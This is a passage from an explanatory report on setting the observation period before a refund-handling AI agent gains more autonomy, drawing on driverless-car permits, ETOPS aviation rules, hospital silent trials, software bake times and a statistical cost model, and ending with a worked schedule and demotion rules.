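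Shajari's system records which evidence depends on which conditions, so that a change leads people to re-examine only the evidence it affects. For the refund shop, such a list might look like this:

| Change | What the earlier record still supports | What the agent has to show again |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor replaces the model | How varied the requests are and how long mistakes take to surface | Its failure rate on all requests |
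| The shop changes payment provider | Its decisions on who gets a refund | That it makes the payments correctly |
| The shop starts to sell furniture | Its decisions on the old products | Its decisions on furniture |
| A new instruction covers gifts | Its decisions on other requests, if a replay gives the same answers | Its decisions on gifts |

The last row needs the replay because a new instruction about gifts could affect other decisions. Anyone who keeps such a list can overlook a connection. A full reset is safer if nobody understands what a change affects.

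An approval can become outdated within hours. Suppose the agent approves a refund on Friday night, the payment waits in a queue, and the shop demotes the agent on Saturday. Shajari gives each version of an agent's authority a number and attaches that number to every approval. The payment system rejects any approval with an old number. Shajari tested this with a trading agent and a simulated broker, so the results don't show how well it would work elsewhere, or how reliably people would record what depends on what.

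### Carrying a record across a change

If the earlier evidence applies only partly, the shop still has to decide how much it counts. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate this for a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer in the same city, using conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states these beliefs:

- For each season, there is an 80% chance that the car fails in at most one traffic scenario in 10,000.
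- There is a 90% chance that the car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter. A comparison of the two seasons supports this, since 14% of winter scenarios involve adverse conditions and only 9% of summer ones do.

The assessor is testing the claim that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. After 200 clean summer scenarios, the assessor can be 84.4% confident in this claim with no winter record, and 89.9% confident with 1,000 clean winter scenarios. Further winter driving adds less and less confidence, because it can't remove the 10% doubt about whether summer is worse. A longer stay at the second level has the same limitation for the owner of the refund shop.

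The winter record is useful only because the car stays the same, and the paper leaves changes to the car's software for later work. Salako and Muhammad mention earlier studies that use a vehicle's safe operation before a change to support claims about an improved version, but these studies also rely on a belief that the change was an improvement. A new language model may be better on average and still handle vouchers worse than the old one.

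For a new model, the shop can test this belief on its archive. Suppose it replays 6,000 old requests whose correct answers it knows, and the new model gets only two wrong. The upper bound on the model's failure rate is then about 0.1%. The replay might take an afternoon, while the original record took four weeks, but it tests only the decisions, not the payments or customers' reactions.

Promotion requires a similar belief that the agent will do no worse when nobody checks its work first. The shop can expect the same kinds of request as before, at least until customers notice that no clerk is checking. The agent's powers will change, because promotion exists to increase them, but the shop doesn't have to increase them all at once. If the agent keeps its old tools and payment limits for the first weeks at the third level, only the clerk's check has gone, and the shop can attribute a rise in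 errors to that. It can then add the new tools one at a time.

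## How other fields set the length of a trial stage

The shop still has to decide how long to wait before adding each new payment tool. Hospitals, cloud companies, and regulators of driverless cars and airliners face the same decision. Some of them explain how they chose the length of the wait, and a few have decades of results.

### Driverless cars in California

In California, a developer must test its self-driving cars first with a safety driver and then without a driver before it can apply to deploy them commercially. Each step needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The DMV required no minimum mileage until it announced revised rules in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

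| Vehicle | Test miles with a safety driver | Test miles without a driver | Further test miles before an expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-speed shuttle | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Car | 50,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Heavy truck | 500,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 |

The adopted text, California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, counts only miles that the vehicle drives autonomously on public roads. The developer must spread them across the *operational design domain*, the roads and conditions in which it intends the vehicle to operate. For trucks, up to 400,000 of the miles at each stage may come from outside California. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) accepts such miles if conditions there, including road type, speed, climate and signage, resemble California's. Car developers can submit evidence from elsewhere, but it doesn't reduce the 50,000 miles required of them.

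According to California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), the department based the 50,000-mile minimum on test data from companies that had already received driverless testing permits, and the 500,000-mile minimum on the distances truck developers had driven elsewhere. It set a lower minimum for shuttles because their routes are more limited. The DMV also says it won't rely on the minimum alone. The developer must describe its *safety case*, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe, and submit data on crashes, hard braking and system failures.

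These numbers come from precedent, and the DMV doesn't connect them to a crash rate it would accept. If a car drives 50,000 miles without a crash, the upper confidence bound on its crash rate is one per 17,000 miles. At the rate in the RAND study, human drivers have about one reported crash per 526,000 miles. A car that crashes ten times as often as that would still have a 39% chance of completing the 50,000 miles without a crash. The distance is also small for the industry, whose test vehicles drove more than 9 million miles in California in the year to November 2025, or 50,000 miles about every two days (California DMV, 2026).

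The DMV has also changed what developers report. They used to report every *disengagement*, meaning any time the car stopped driving itself, including when a test driver took over as a precaution. Now they report only those that follow a malfunction, because the DMV found that the old reports gave little insight into safety. The refund shop would make a similar change if it stopped counting the clerk's wording corrections as errors. But somebody then has to judge which cases count, and a developer that wants a permit has a reason to judge leniently.

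A developer that wants to expand its driverless testing, for example to faster roads, must first test the expansion with a safety driver again, for half the original distance for cars and trucks. SVLG, a Silicon Valley business association, objected that seemingly arbitrary changes, such as different operating hours or a few extra local roads, could require a truck developer to drive another 250,000 miles. The objection is reasonable for a few similar roads but weaker for operating hours, since a truck tested by day may have trouble seeing at night.

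### What Cruise's permits showed

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, received its driverless testing permit in October 2020 and its deployment permit in September 2021. California required no minimum mileage then, but Cruise's test cars drove about 770,000 miles there in the year to November 2020, fifteen times what the state now requires at that stage.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had not shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged the pedestrian. Cruise disputed this.

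When Cruise recalled its software that November, it estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The chance of seeing one in the 100,000 test miles that California now requires would be between 0.1% and 1%. Even a test ten times as long would probably have missed the problem. A developer could have tested for it on a closed track, but only if it had anticipated a pedestrian under the car.

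Passing the stages also couldn't show how Cruise would treat its regulator after a serious accident, because mileage measures only the car's performance. The company's conduct was part of the reason for the suspension. The revised rules rely more on control after approval. The DMV can now restrict a fleet's size, area or speed instead of having to choose between full permission and suspension.

The comparison with cars fails for an AI agent mainly because a crash is usually obvious at once, whereas a wrong refund can stay hidden for weeks. The shop also evaluates the agent it wants to give more autonomy, with no outside department to review its data.

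### Airliners far from an airport

If one engine of a twin-engine airliner fails over an ocean, the other has to carry the aircraft to an airport. The rules for such flights, known as *ETOPS*, limit how many minutes away that airport may be when flying on one engine. The aircraft type and the airline need separate approvals, based on different evidence.

For the aircraft type, *Appendix K* from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) offers three methods. The first, based on service experience, requires the worldwide fleet with that combination of airframe and engine to have accumulated at least 250,000 engine-hours. The FAA may accept fewer if the applicant has other evidence, such as the engine's record on a different aircraft. The rate at which engines shut down in flight must also stay below a limit, which is stricter for longer diversions.

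A simple calculation shows why. If each engine shuts down at rate λ per hour, one of the two will do so at rate 2λ. The chance that the other then shuts down during a diversion of *t* hours is about λ*t*, so the chance of losing both, per hour of flight, is about

2λ²*t*.

| Longest diversion | Shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance of losing both engines, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
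| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 10 in a billion |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 2.4 in a billion |
| 330 minutes | 0.01 | 1.1 in a billion |

The calculation combines two events that are each common enough to count, so nobody has to observe a billion flight hours to support these figures. The evidence for each event can still be limited. The 180-minute limit allows a fleet five shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours, but the fleet could have at most one in that time to show with 95% confidence that its true rate is below the limit.

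The calculation also assumes that the engines fail independently. On 24 August 2001, an Air Transat Airbus A330 on an ETOPS flight lost both engines over the Atlantic because of a fuel leak. Mechanics had fitted mismatched parts that damaged a fuel line, and the crew then fed fuel from the intact side into the leak. The aircraft glided to the Azores, and everyone on board survived. A shop that counts on two safeguards, such as the agent's own check and a second model's review, should ask whether the same mistake could get past both.

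An airline's own approval has traditionally depended on calendar time. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (2007), an airline usually had to operate a specific aircraft for one year before it could be approved for 120-minute diversions, and for another year before 180-minute diversions. The FAA grants authority beyond 180 minutes only to airlines that already have 180-minute authority for the same aircraft and engines. For the longest diversions, the airline must have held at least 180-minute authority for 24 months in a row, including 12 at 240 minutes.

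A year of one airline's flights provides little evidence about engine reliability. Three aircraft that each fly 4,000 hours a year accumulate 24,000 engine-hours, so even at the 180-minute limit they would have a shutdown only about once every two years. The year does give the airline time to show that its maintenance and flight planning work. The rules for smaller operators in FAA (2012) also require 12 months of international flights before an operator can apply. Flights to Canada and Mexico don't count, but flights to Hawaii do, presumably because they cross an ocean.

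An airline can shorten the wait with other evidence. Boeing's *ETOPS* (2018) compares two methods. With the in-service method, an airline starts at 75 or 90 minutes and gathers about 12 months of experience. With the accelerated method, it can have up to 180 minutes from the day the aircraft enters service. The Flight Safety Foundation mentions accelerated approval after six months, which is meant to confirm that the airline has sound processes and is committed to them. *CAAP 21*, guidance from the United Arab Emirates' aviation authority (GCAA), also lets airlines reduce the in-service experience required or substitute something else for it.

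Manufacturers have a similar route, called *Early ETOPS*. They design the aircraft to avoid known causes of shutdowns and test it more heavily instead of waiting for service experience. One test puts an engine through 3,000 simulated flights and three long diversions. According to EncycloReader, an encyclopedia site, the Boeing 777 was the first aircraft to enter service with 180-minute approval. European regulators had access to the same aircraft and test results but did not accept them as a full substitute for service experience. They started the 777 at 120 minutes and asked each airline for a year without trouble before allowing 180.

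The division between aircraft and airline is useful for AI agents. A vendor that supplies a thousand shops could collect evidence about the model, and each shop could collect evidence about its own payment limits, reviewers and tools. But airlines have to report engine shutdowns, while a shop may never tell its vendor about a wrong refund. A vendor may also replace its model within weeks, whereas an engine type stays in service for decades.

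### Silent trials in hospitals

Hospitals have a trial stage much like the refund agent's first level. In a *silent trial*, a model makes predictions from live patient data, but clinicians don't see the predictions, so the model can't affect anyone's care.

*The silent trial* describes a trial that exposed a failure in a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. The developers measured the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random infant with an obstruction than to a random infant without one. This was 90% in development but fell to 50% in the silent trial, no better than guessing. The developers found that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney was obstructed, and that the image format had changed. After they corrected for these differences, the figure rose to between 85% and 91% in two further sets of silent-trial data.

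That trial was useful because it used current patients and images, and a failure this large would show up quickly. The usual length of a silent trial is much less clear. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* examines models that predict which hospital patients are about to deteriorate. The silent trials it covers lasted from two weeks to ten months and averaged 4.4 months. The small clinical trials, in which staff used the predictions, lasted from one to 24 months and averaged 10.1 months.

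Every group that reported lower mortality had run a small clinical trial, typically for about ten months. Three quarters of these groups had also run a silent trial, which lasted about 2.7 months, less than the average for all groups. The review therefore contains no evidence for choosing a four-month silent trial over a two-month one. It also doesn't show that shorter silent trials are better, because it covers few groups and they differed in many other ways.

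There is no common standard for justifying the length of a silent trial. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov, Semmler and colleagues, 2026) found that terms and reporting vary widely and that there is no formal guidance for silent evaluation in healthcare, according to a summary in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*. An international group called Project CANAIRI is now writing guidance, and its leader wants silent trials to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

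Some recent papers define the stage by what the team has to learn. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends freezing the model and then checking things such as its accuracy across patient groups, how much data is missing, and how often patients fall outside the population it was built for. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* also requires documented stress tests before the next stage, such as tests on images badly distorted by metal implants.

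A team can use such a list to set the length of a trial once it decides how precise each answer must be. Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients a month, 2% of them deteriorate, and the model catches about 80% of those. To measure the share it catches to within ten percentage points, the hospital needs about 62 patients who deteriorate, which takes three months. If only 0.2% of patients deteriorate, reaching that number takes two and a half years.

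Hospitals can also look for an outcome that appears sooner. *AI as an intervention* suggests that a silent trial measure an early outcome that correlates with the one that matters. The refund shop could count payments that its bank flags within a day instead of waiting for the month-end accounts. This saves time only if the flags correlate with the later losses, and to check that, the shop needs some past cases with records of both.

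A silent trial is less informative for an agent than for a model that makes a single prediction. If the refund agent tries to ask a customer for a photograph, the customer never receives the request, so the shop doesn't find out what the agent would have done with the reply. A silent trial covers a smaller share of a long task than of a short one.

### Bake time in software releases

Large cloud companies release a new version of their software to a few machines, then to one region, and then to larger groups of regions. After each step they wait and watch their alarms, and they call this wait the *bake time*.

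In an article for Amazon's Builders' Library, the engineer Clare Liguori describes a typical release process at AWS. The process waits at least an hour after the new version reaches a small first part of production, at least 12 hours after the first wave of regions, and at least two to four hours after each later wave. A team can add a traffic condition, such as 100 requests to a particular function, so that a period with little traffic doesn't count as a test. If a serious alarm goes off during the wait, the system automatically restores the old version.

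Microsoft's guidance for users of its Azure cloud recommends waiting hours or days, rather than minutes, before releasing a new version to the next group. It advises teams to wait longer with each successive group, so that the release passes through different time zones and daily patterns of use. AWS does the opposite and waits longest near the start, when it knows least about the new version. Both companies want the wait to include enough real use.

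A team can calculate a bake time from its traffic and the delay of its alarms. If a fault affects a share *q* of requests, *K* requests an hour reach the new version, and an alarm takes *D* hours to respond, the wait should be at least

3/(*qK*) + *D*

for a 95% chance that the fault occurs and triggers the alarm. This assumes that a single failure is enough to set the alarm off. With a fault in one request in 1,000, 1,000 requests an hour and a 15-minute delay, the wait is 3 hours and 15 minutes. With 100 requests an hour, it is more than 30 hours. Google's engineers add a practical limit: a team that releases every day can't test each version for a week if it tests only one at a time.

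Google also had an outage that no reasonable bake time would have prevented. On 29 May 2025, it began releasing new code for checking customers' quotas. The region-by-region release caused no trouble because the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy was present. On 12 June, somebody added a policy with blank fields. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and the code crashed in every region. Google had staged the release of the code but not of the data that triggered the fault. A refund agent has the same weakness if the shop tests new versions carefully but lets anyone edit the return policy that the agent reads.

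For the refund agent, *D* is the discovery lag. The busy shop needs only one working day to encounter a fault that affects 1% of requests, but if such mistakes take six weeks to surface, a 12-hour bake time will miss nearly all of them. Alarms detect crashes, slow responses and error messages, but a refund to the wrong person causes none of these. The shop may also never recover the money, whereas AWS can undo a release.

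### Four ways to arrive at a number

These fields use four methods to set the length of a trial stage. The table applies each method to the refund shop, using a failure limit of 1%, a mean discovery lag of six weeks, a quarterly cycle of work, and the Cloud Security Alliance's period before an agent acts alone.

| Method | Where other fields use it | Busy shop | Quiet shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target failure rate | Engine shutdown limits in ETOPS | 299 clean cases, one working day | 299 clean cases, 30 weeks |
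| Discovery lag | Alarm delay in bake times | 18 weeks after the last case | 18 weeks after the last case |
| Representative cycle of work | Microsoft's advice on daily patterns | 13 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Precedent | California's test miles | 8 weeks | 8 weeks |

By 18 weeks, 95% of mistakes would have surfaced if the chance of discovery were the same every day. The methods give such different answers because each guards against a different error by the shop. Setting a target failure rate keeps the shop from relying on too few cases. Waiting for the discovery lag keeps it from counting hidden failures as successes, and observing a full cycle of work keeps it from judging the agent on an easy month.

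A target rate is the easiest of these to defend, because anyone can check the calculation and argue about the limit. It works for engines partly because a shutdown is clearly defined and the engine changes little over the years. With an AI agent, people can disagree about whether a generous refund was a failure, and an update can suddenly change the failure rate.

To use the discovery lag, an organization has to know how long failures take to surface. A cloud company chooses its own alarms and can measure their delay by causing faults on purpose. The shop has to estimate its lag from the mistakes it has already found, so the estimate leaves out the mistakes that take longest to surface.

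A trial that lasts for a cycle of work is easy to explain and makes sense where conditions repeat. Web traffic, for example, rises and falls every day whether or not a company releases new software. But refund requests partly depend on the agent's own decisions, so the second quarter can be harder than the first.

Following precedent is the quickest method, and it gives applicants a number they know others have met. Whether the number is a good one depends on how those others performed afterwards. California had approved Cruise, among other companies, for driverless testing before it set the 50,000-mile minimum, although the DMV doesn't say whose data it used. A regulator that derives a minimum from approved applicants without checking their later performance may turn an earlier mistake into a standard. Aviation regulators have a better basis for revising their numbers, because they can compare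 engine shutdown rates before and after they allow longer diversions. An organization that copies the Cloud Security Alliance's eight-week period has no such results to check it against.

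## Choosing a period, and the risks of an arbitrary one

If an organisation copies an eight-week period that nobody derived, the period may happen to suit its agent, but no one can tell whether it is too short or too long.

### Harms of a number that nobody derived

A period that is too short gives false assurance. Two weeks without an error at the quiet shop can't rule out that the agent gets one refund in ten wrong. But the owner may give the clerk other work and raise the payment limit because the agent has passed its trial. The owner might have been more careful without a trial.

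A period that is too long wastes the clerk's time and can also weaken supervision. According to a post on tianpan.co, after 90 days without a mistake, supervisors expect the agent to be right and stop looking closely, which is a different problem from fatigue. The post cites aviation research but has no data of its own on this. It recommends regularly testing whether supervisors can still recognise a bad decision, as airlines test their pilots.

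People may also try to get around a long observation period. A clerk might let the agent use her own login, or a department might buy another tool that the rule doesn't cover. Either could result in less supervision than a shorter period that people accepted.

An organization that copies an observation period from elsewhere ignores differences in what mistakes cost. The Cloud Security Alliance lists both preparing purchase orders and writing marketing content as work for its second level, and requires four weeks at that level. Ordering 10,000 kettles instead of 1,000 could cost far more than publishing a dull slogan.

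An agent can also complete its period on easy work. tianpan.co gives the example of an agent that is 99% accurate when it reads data but gets 15% of its write operations wrong. If nine in ten operations are reads, its overall accuracy is 97.6%, so it would pass the Alliance's 95% requirement despite its write errors. The refund shop would have the same problem if the clerk gave the agent only simple returns during the trial.

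Finally, a team may treat completing the period as enough to grant more autonomy, because the date is the only condition it can check without opening the agent's record. One remedy is to end the period with an event that provides evidence. *Insights*, a page of notes on trust between software agents, calls each boundary between stages a cliff and recommends justifying it with a distinct check or a change in how trust works. The shop could justify a boundary with the completed monthly reconciliation, since reaching the 28th day isn't evidence by itself.

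### The case for a simple rule

A fixed number is still easy to plan around, to audit and to defend against a manager in a hurry.

Legal scholars have studied this choice as one between rules and standards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes them by when someone decides what the law requires. A speed limit is a rule because lawmakers choose the number before anyone drives. If the law only requires drivers to keep to a reasonable speed, that is a standard, and a court decides afterwards what was reasonable. Rules usually take more work to create and standards take more work to apply, so a rule is most useful where similar cases come up often. A company with 200 similar agents can work out a period once and use it for all of them, while a shop with one agent saves much less work.

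A rule fits some cases badly. An eight-week minimum holds back agents that were ready after two weeks and makes others eligible too early. But Kaplow distinguishes how detailed a law is from when its content is decided. A company can therefore set a formula in advance that calculates each agent's period from its traffic and discovery lag. If the company also decides in advance who measures these inputs, a manager can't easily bargain over the result.

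Sometimes no calculation can settle how long the period should be. Vermeule (2017), in *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law*, argues that an arbitrary decision can be rational in such cases. He distinguishes a *first-order reason*, which favours one option over the others, from a *second-order reason*, which favours choosing some option without saying which.

Vermeule's example is a US interior secretary who had to decide whether to list a species of lizard as threatened. Scientists had discredited the old method of counting the lizards, and the new one wasn't yet reliable. The secretary found that the populations were persisting, and an appeals court rejected the finding for lack of evidence. Vermeule objects that the court could have rejected the opposite finding on the same ground. He treats this symmetry as a sign that first-order reasons have run out.

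The choice between four and five weeks is often like this. Anyone who rejects four weeks as arbitrary could reject five for the same reason, and the shop has to pick some date. But the argument doesn't defend four weeks at the quiet shop, because the agent will have handled only 40 requests by then, which is a good first-order reason to prefer a longer period.

Vermeule also assumes that the decision-maker has already gathered all the information worth gathering. Gersen and Vermeule (2016), in *Thin Rationality Review*, add that agencies with limited time, information and resources often have good reasons to fall short of ideal rationality. A small team could use this argument to defend a round-number period for a low-risk agent. But the refund shop cannot, because in an afternoon it could count its requests and look up how long past mistakes took to surface.

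A longer period can also be the less cautious choice. Vermeule points out that caution can favour either side of a decision, depending on which error is worse. If the clerk makes more mistakes than the agent, a longer trial harms customers.

### A model of the cost of waiting

Software engineers have long faced a similar choice about when to stop testing. According to *Optimum Testing Time of Software using Size-Biased Concepts* (2019), Dalal and Mallows described it in 1988 as a trade-off between the cost of testing and the expected loss from the faults that remain. A simple version of this trade-off also works for choosing the length of an AI agent's observation period.

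Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent has a flaw that causes failures at an average rate of λ a day. Each day of delay costs *c*, and promoting a flawed agent costs *K*. If a failure occurs during the observation period, the shop notices it and doesn't promote the agent. The chance that the agent has the flaw and shows no failure for *T* days is 0.1·e^(−λ*T*), so the expected cost of waiting *T* days is

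*cT* + 0.1·*K*·e^(−λ*T*).

One more day costs *c* and reduces the expected loss by about 0.1·*K*·λ·e^(−λ*T*). This saving shrinks as the clean record grows. The best time to stop is when the saving has fallen to *c*, which happens at

*T* = (1/λ) · ln(0.1·*K*·λ/*c*).

If the logarithm is negative, even the first day of observation loses more than it saves, so the best *T* is zero. The table shows the result for different values of *K*/*c*, the loss from promoting a flawed agent measured in days of delay.

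| A flawed agent fails on average every | *K*/*c* = 500 | *K*/*c* = 5,000 | *K*/*c* = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day (λ = 1) | 4 days | 6 days | 9 days |
| 10 days (λ = 0.1) | 16 days | 39 days | 62 days |
| 100 days (λ = 0.01) | 0 | 161 days | 391 days |
| 1,000 days (λ = 0.001) | 0 | 0 | 1,609 days |

If a flawed agent fails once every ten days on average, a loss a hundred times greater lengthens the observation period only from 16 days to 62, because the remaining risk falls by almost two thirds with every ten days without a failure.

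If the flaw causes a failure only once every 1,000 days on average and *K*/*c* is 500, the best waiting period is zero. Promotion still carries risk, because the 10% chance of a flaw remains and its expected loss equals the cost of 50 days of delay. But the flaw would have a 94% chance of staying hidden through even a 62-day wait, so a lower payment limit would work better than waiting. A limit that cut the loss by four fifths would reduce the expected loss by the cost of 40 days of delay.

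With the same rare failures and a *K*/*c* of 50,000, the formula recommends more than four years, which in practice means leaving the agent at its current level. Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009), in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*, describe both extremes for an older formula by Goel and Okumoto. If testing or delay is very expensive, that formula recommends no testing, and if faults after release are very expensive, it tends to recommend not using the system. The formula is

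*T* = (1/*b*) · ln(*ab*(*c*₂ − *c*₁)/*c*₃),

where *a* is the expected number of faults, *b* is the rate at which testing finds each one, *c*₂ − *c*₁ is the extra cost of fixing a fault after release, and *c*₃ is the daily cost of testing. With an expected 0.1 faults and an extra cost of *K*, it is the same as the agent's formula.

A shop rarely knows λ, but for any λ, the agent's formula gives a wait of at most 0.1·*K*/(e·*c*), or about 3.7% of *K*/*c*. With *K*/*c* at 500, this limit is 18 days. An eight-week wait can be the best choice only if promoting a flawed agent costs at least as much as 1,500 days of delay.

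### What the model leaves out

In the model, the shop notices failures immediately. If every failure takes a week to surface, the shop has to wait a week longer for the same evidence, so the 16 days become 23. If failures take six weeks to surface, the wait becomes 58 days, and the remaining risk is equivalent to another ten days of delay. The total of 68 days is more than the 50 days of delay that promoting the agent at once would be equivalent to. Waiting is then the worse choice, and the shop should find its failures sooner.

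The model also treats *K* as fixed, although the shop can limit the loss by continuing to watch the agent after promotion. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) cites work by Jiang and colleagues on software that its developers continue to test after release. Such testing can justify an earlier release and still lead to fewer failures in use, even if more bugs remain at release. Watching the agent after promotion helps less with refunds that the shop can't recover.

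The 10% chance of a flaw is a guess, so people can bargain over it. If a manager talks the owner down to 5%, the required period falls from 16 days to nine. Nobody can shorten an arbitrary period this way, because it has no inputs to argue over. The owner should therefore set the inputs before the trial starts, when nobody yet knows which values would favour the agent.

Inputs that a team estimates from the record cause a different problem, because early estimates can lead the team to release too soon. In *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, Nagaraju and Fiondella applied the Goel–Okumoto formula to a record of 397 software faults. They assumed, for illustration, that fixing a fault costs $100 before release and $15,000 afterwards, and they updated the estimates at regular intervals, as a team would during testing. Releasing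 the software when the formula first recommended it would have cost 21% more than releasing on the best date in hindsight. Waiting another 20 intervals would have reduced the excess to about 5%, and waiting about 40 would have nearly eliminated it.

This is one data set, and Nagaraju and Fiondella write that most such formulas are unused or untested. The model also assumes a single kind of flaw with a constant failure rate, so it can't represent a problem that occurs only at month-end. The model is better used to check a period that the shop has derived in other ways.

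### A complete choice for the refund agent

Suppose the busy shop wants to let its agent pay refunds of up to $200 without approval. Of its 300 daily requests, 240 are within this limit. The trial starts on Monday 1 February, with the agent recommending and the clerk approving.

The shop first sets a tolerable failure rate by finding the rate at which the clerk's check saves only as much as it costs. The check takes a minute, which costs about 50 cents, and catches 80% of mistakes. If a wrong refund costs $60 on average and the agent's failure rate is *p*, each check saves an average of 0.8 × $60 × *p*. This equals 50 cents when *p* is about 1%, so the shop chooses 1% as its limit.

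To show a mistake rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the shop can allow at most two mistakes in 628 cases. Since the clerk misses some mistakes, an accountant rechecks 30 randomly chosen recommendations within the limit each day, and only these count toward the 628. Collecting them takes 21 working days, so the last one is from 1 March. The shop also plants a few mistakes to test the accountant.

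The shop's calendar condition is that the observation period must include a month-end and the week when the finance team closes the accounts. That week ends on 5 March. The clerk will approve every payment in the week from 31 March, even if the agent has been promoted by then, so the shop doesn't wait for the end of the quarter.

The discovery lag is the biggest problem. With a mean lag of six weeks, it would take until 5 July, 18 weeks after the last counted case, for 95% of mistakes to surface. The shop therefore reconciles its accounts weekly and asks its bank to report suspicious payments at once. If this cuts the mean lag to one week, the shop has to wait only three weeks, until 22 March.

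The shop also sets a limit on the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next request is of a new kind. It chooses 0.2% because the agent would then pay an unfamiliar refund about every two days, and the clerk has time to look at each one. If the first 2,000 requests include 14 kinds seen once and six seen twice, the shop forecasts that the estimate will fall to 0.2% on 23 February. The shop recalculates the estimate daily and requires it to stay below the limit for five working days.

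| Requirement | Earliest date | Recalculate if |
|---|---|---|
| At most two mistakes in 628 rechecked recommendations | 1 March | The cost of a mistake or of the clerk's check changes |
| A month-end and the week after it | 5 March | The finance team changes how it closes the accounts |
| Three weeks after the last counted case | 22 March | Mistakes take longer than expected to surface |
| At most a 0.2% chance that the next request is of a new kind, for five working days | 1 March, by the forecast | The shop adds products or the estimate falls more slowly |

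The longest requirement ends on 22 March, so the minimum observation period is seven weeks. The clerk's approvals cost $120 a day, or $4,200 over 35 working days.

The cost model can show whether this is reasonable. The shop guesses that promoting a flawed agent would cost $60,000, mainly because fraudsters would share a trick that works. That is the cost of 500 days of delay. If a flawed agent fails every ten working days on average, and failures take three weeks to surface, the best wait is 31 working days. This is close to 35, but partly by luck, since the shop guessed both the loss and the 10% chance of a flaw.

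The quiet shop would need 393 working days to collect 628 cases under the same limit, even if it rechecked every one. But the clerk's checks cost only 80 cents a day, so the wait would cost about $314. The shop can also leave the agent at the second level permanently, because promotion would save the clerk less than two minutes a day.

The busy shop next decides how much of the trial to repeat after a change. If it switches to a new model, it restarts the count of rechecked cases and observes the new model through a month-end. It continues the count of kinds of request, because that count describes what customers ask for. For any smaller change, the shop replays old requests and repeats only the parts of the trial that the change affects.

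Exceptions also need a rule. Only the owner, not the manager whose budget benefits, can grant one, and the owner has to state in writing which requirement is relaxed and what protection replaces it. For example, the owner could let the agent start before 22 March if it pays only refunds of up to $50. tianpan.co recommends raising the limit in steps anyway, from $50 to $100 and then $200, as the agent builds a record at each amount. If the owner grants exceptions to most agents, the shop should recalculate the period.

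After promotion, the agent starts with ten payments a day, and the accountant checks them all because the agent's earlier record comes from work that a clerk approved. Once it handles all 240, the accountant checks a random 30 a day. The agent immediately goes back to recommending if it causes a critical incident, which the shop defines as a payment above the limit or a total of more than $1,000 to one fraudster. It also goes back if the accountant finds five or more mistakes in a week's 150 checks. An agent that gets 5% of refunds wrong has an 87% chance of reaching that number in any week, and one at the 1% error limit has a 2% chance.

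A faster trigger could demote too many good agents. tianpan.co suggests demoting an agent automatically when its error rate exceeds 5% over an hour. The agent makes about 30 payments an hour, so two mistakes in an hour would trigger a demotion. If the shop noticed every mistake within the hour, an agent with an error rate at the 1% limit would be demoted on about one day in four.

Demotion can be partial. Shajari treats authority as a set of separate limits and permissions, so the shop could reduce the payment limit or require approval only for disputed claims. The shop can also demote the agent before customers are affected. *Soei* demotes an agent automatically if replayed tasks show a decline, for example after a model upgrade, and the shop can replay its archive in the same way. To return to the higher level, the agent must meet the promotion conditions again and get a new authorisation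 from a person, as Weber and Taneja also require.

The shop records who approved the promotion, what the figures were and what the agent may now do, as tianpan.co recommends. It also records the reason for each requirement, so that a later owner can recalculate the period. For example, if the average cost of a wrong refund rises from $60 to $120, the clerk's check pays for itself as long as the failure rate is at least about 0.5%. The next agent would then need about 1,260 rechecked cases, or 42 working days at 30 a day.
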